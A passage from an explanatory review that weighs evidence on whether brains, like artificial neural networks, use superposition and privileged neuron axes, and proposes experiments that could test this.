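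However, Longon and colleagues separated features only in the networks, not in the brain data. The improvement therefore provides little evidence about whether the brain uses superposition, which they call uncertain. They also accept that an autoencoder might construct new variables that happen to be useful, instead of recovering ones the network already had.

More readable variables don't always predict brain activity better. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Murphy and others on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what words mean. When people were tested on whether they could make sense of the individual numbers, their accuracy was 92 per cent for sparse vectors and 46 per cent for ordinary ones, but both kinds predicted brain scans about equally well.

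### Whether the neurons' own axes matter

If neurons were arbitrary axes, two brains could represent the same information even if no neuron in one resembled any neuron in the other. Many comparison methods can't detect this mismatch between neurons. If network B were network A rotated by 45 degrees, linear regression and representational similarity analysis would both give a perfect score, although each neuron's correlation with its best match would be only 0.71. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes a related concern that linear regression is too flexible to distinguish the right model of a brain from a wrong one.

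In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) developed a stricter measure that pairs individual neurons, splitting the pairings when one population is larger than the other. They applied it to networks trained from different random starts while gradually rotating the axes of one network. The results indicated that the original axes were special, since rotating arbitrary axes should make no difference.

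Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher extended this approach to brains in work first reported in 2024. A later summary, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), reports that axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The shared axes also kept fewer neurons active and reduced the wiring needed downstream.

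This is the best evidence here that neurons are more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates, in brains as well as in networks. But a match can be better than a match between rotated axes and still be poor. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar comparison on GPT-2, and only a few per cent of neurons passed their threshold. In fMRI data, the axes are voxels rather than single neurons. Voxels could match between people because cells that respond to similar things are close together, as they are in the face patches, even if no single cell in one brain had a counterpart in the other.

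A preferred axis may also be hard to interpret. Longon and colleagues suggest that different networks might learn similar mixtures of features. If so, neurons could match across networks even though each responded to several unrelated things. This would reconcile the preferred axes with Klindt's finding that combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than individual neurons.

Theorists have proposed several reasons why preferred axes should arise. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* examines the role of each neuron's nonlinear function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks are small enough and their task is hard enough, similarity up to a linear transformation in neighbouring layers forces their individual units to match as well. How far this applies to a brain depends on whether the brain is "minimal" in this sense, which is far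 from obvious.

Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that under certain conditions each neuron ends up representing exactly one feature. The number of neurons must equal the number of features, activations can't be negative, and the network must favour low activity. The ban on negative activations excludes some mixtures of features, such as 0.71(x₁ − x₂), which would be negative whenever only x₂ was active. It allows mixtures with positive weights, but the preference for low activity rules those out. The theorem no longer applies when there are fewer neurons than the task requires.

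Zhou and Klindt's theory suggests that readable neurons in one system should tend to have close matches in another. They found this pattern in all 12 comparisons among four image networks, and more weakly in language models. In two monkeys, with 110 and 58 recorded neurons, the correlations between readability and match were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was significant. With so few neurons, they would have had to reach about 0.19 and 0.26 to be significant, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of the size it found and is not evidence for or against the theory in brains.

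### What would show superposition in a brain

Small recordings can make a brain look as if it uses superposition when it does not. The rotated pair of neurons described earlier holds two features in two dimensions, but a physiologist who recorded only one of the neurons would find both features in a single dimension. Someone who records a few hundred cells from a large area has the same problem, and fMRI mixes the signals further. So even if an autoencoder recovered more features than there were recorded neurons, the area as a whole might still have more dimensions than features.

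For a convincing test, experimenters would need to record nearly all the neurons that carry signals from one area to another, since the receiving area has to work with whatever they send. They would also need many more pictures than neurons, to avoid the limit that 24 conditions set on Rigotti's task. They would then count the features they could recover from activity on new pictures. Features would have to vary independently to count separately, which rules out Olah's "car or cat". Repeating the count on an untrained network, or on a random mixture of the pictures' own properties, would show how many features the method finds when nothing has been learned. If the brain's count exceeded both this baseline and the number of neurons, that would be strong evidence of superposition.

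A less demanding experiment could look for interference. In network A above, a picture of a cat beside a car would set the first neuron to zero, and both the cat and the car would disappear from the readout. This would not happen with a cat beside a tree. So if a brain area uses superposition, some pairs of features should be harder to recover together than others, and the overlap between their activity patterns should predict which. Neurons also tend to respond less to each of two objects shown together, for reasons unrelated to superposition, so the experimenters would have to compare overlapping pairs with non-overlapping ones. Recording only some of the neurons could create false overlaps here too, but the experimenters could check this by recording more neurons, which should shrink the false overlaps but not those in the area's own code.

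To show that the brain uses the recovered features, researchers would have to produce the activity pattern for one feature and check whether only the matching behaviour changed. This would require controlling individual neurons, which an ordinary electrode can't do. Small brains are the most promising place to try. In the fly, the connectome already gives a full count of the neurons on a pathway, and geneticists can switch chosen cell types on or off.
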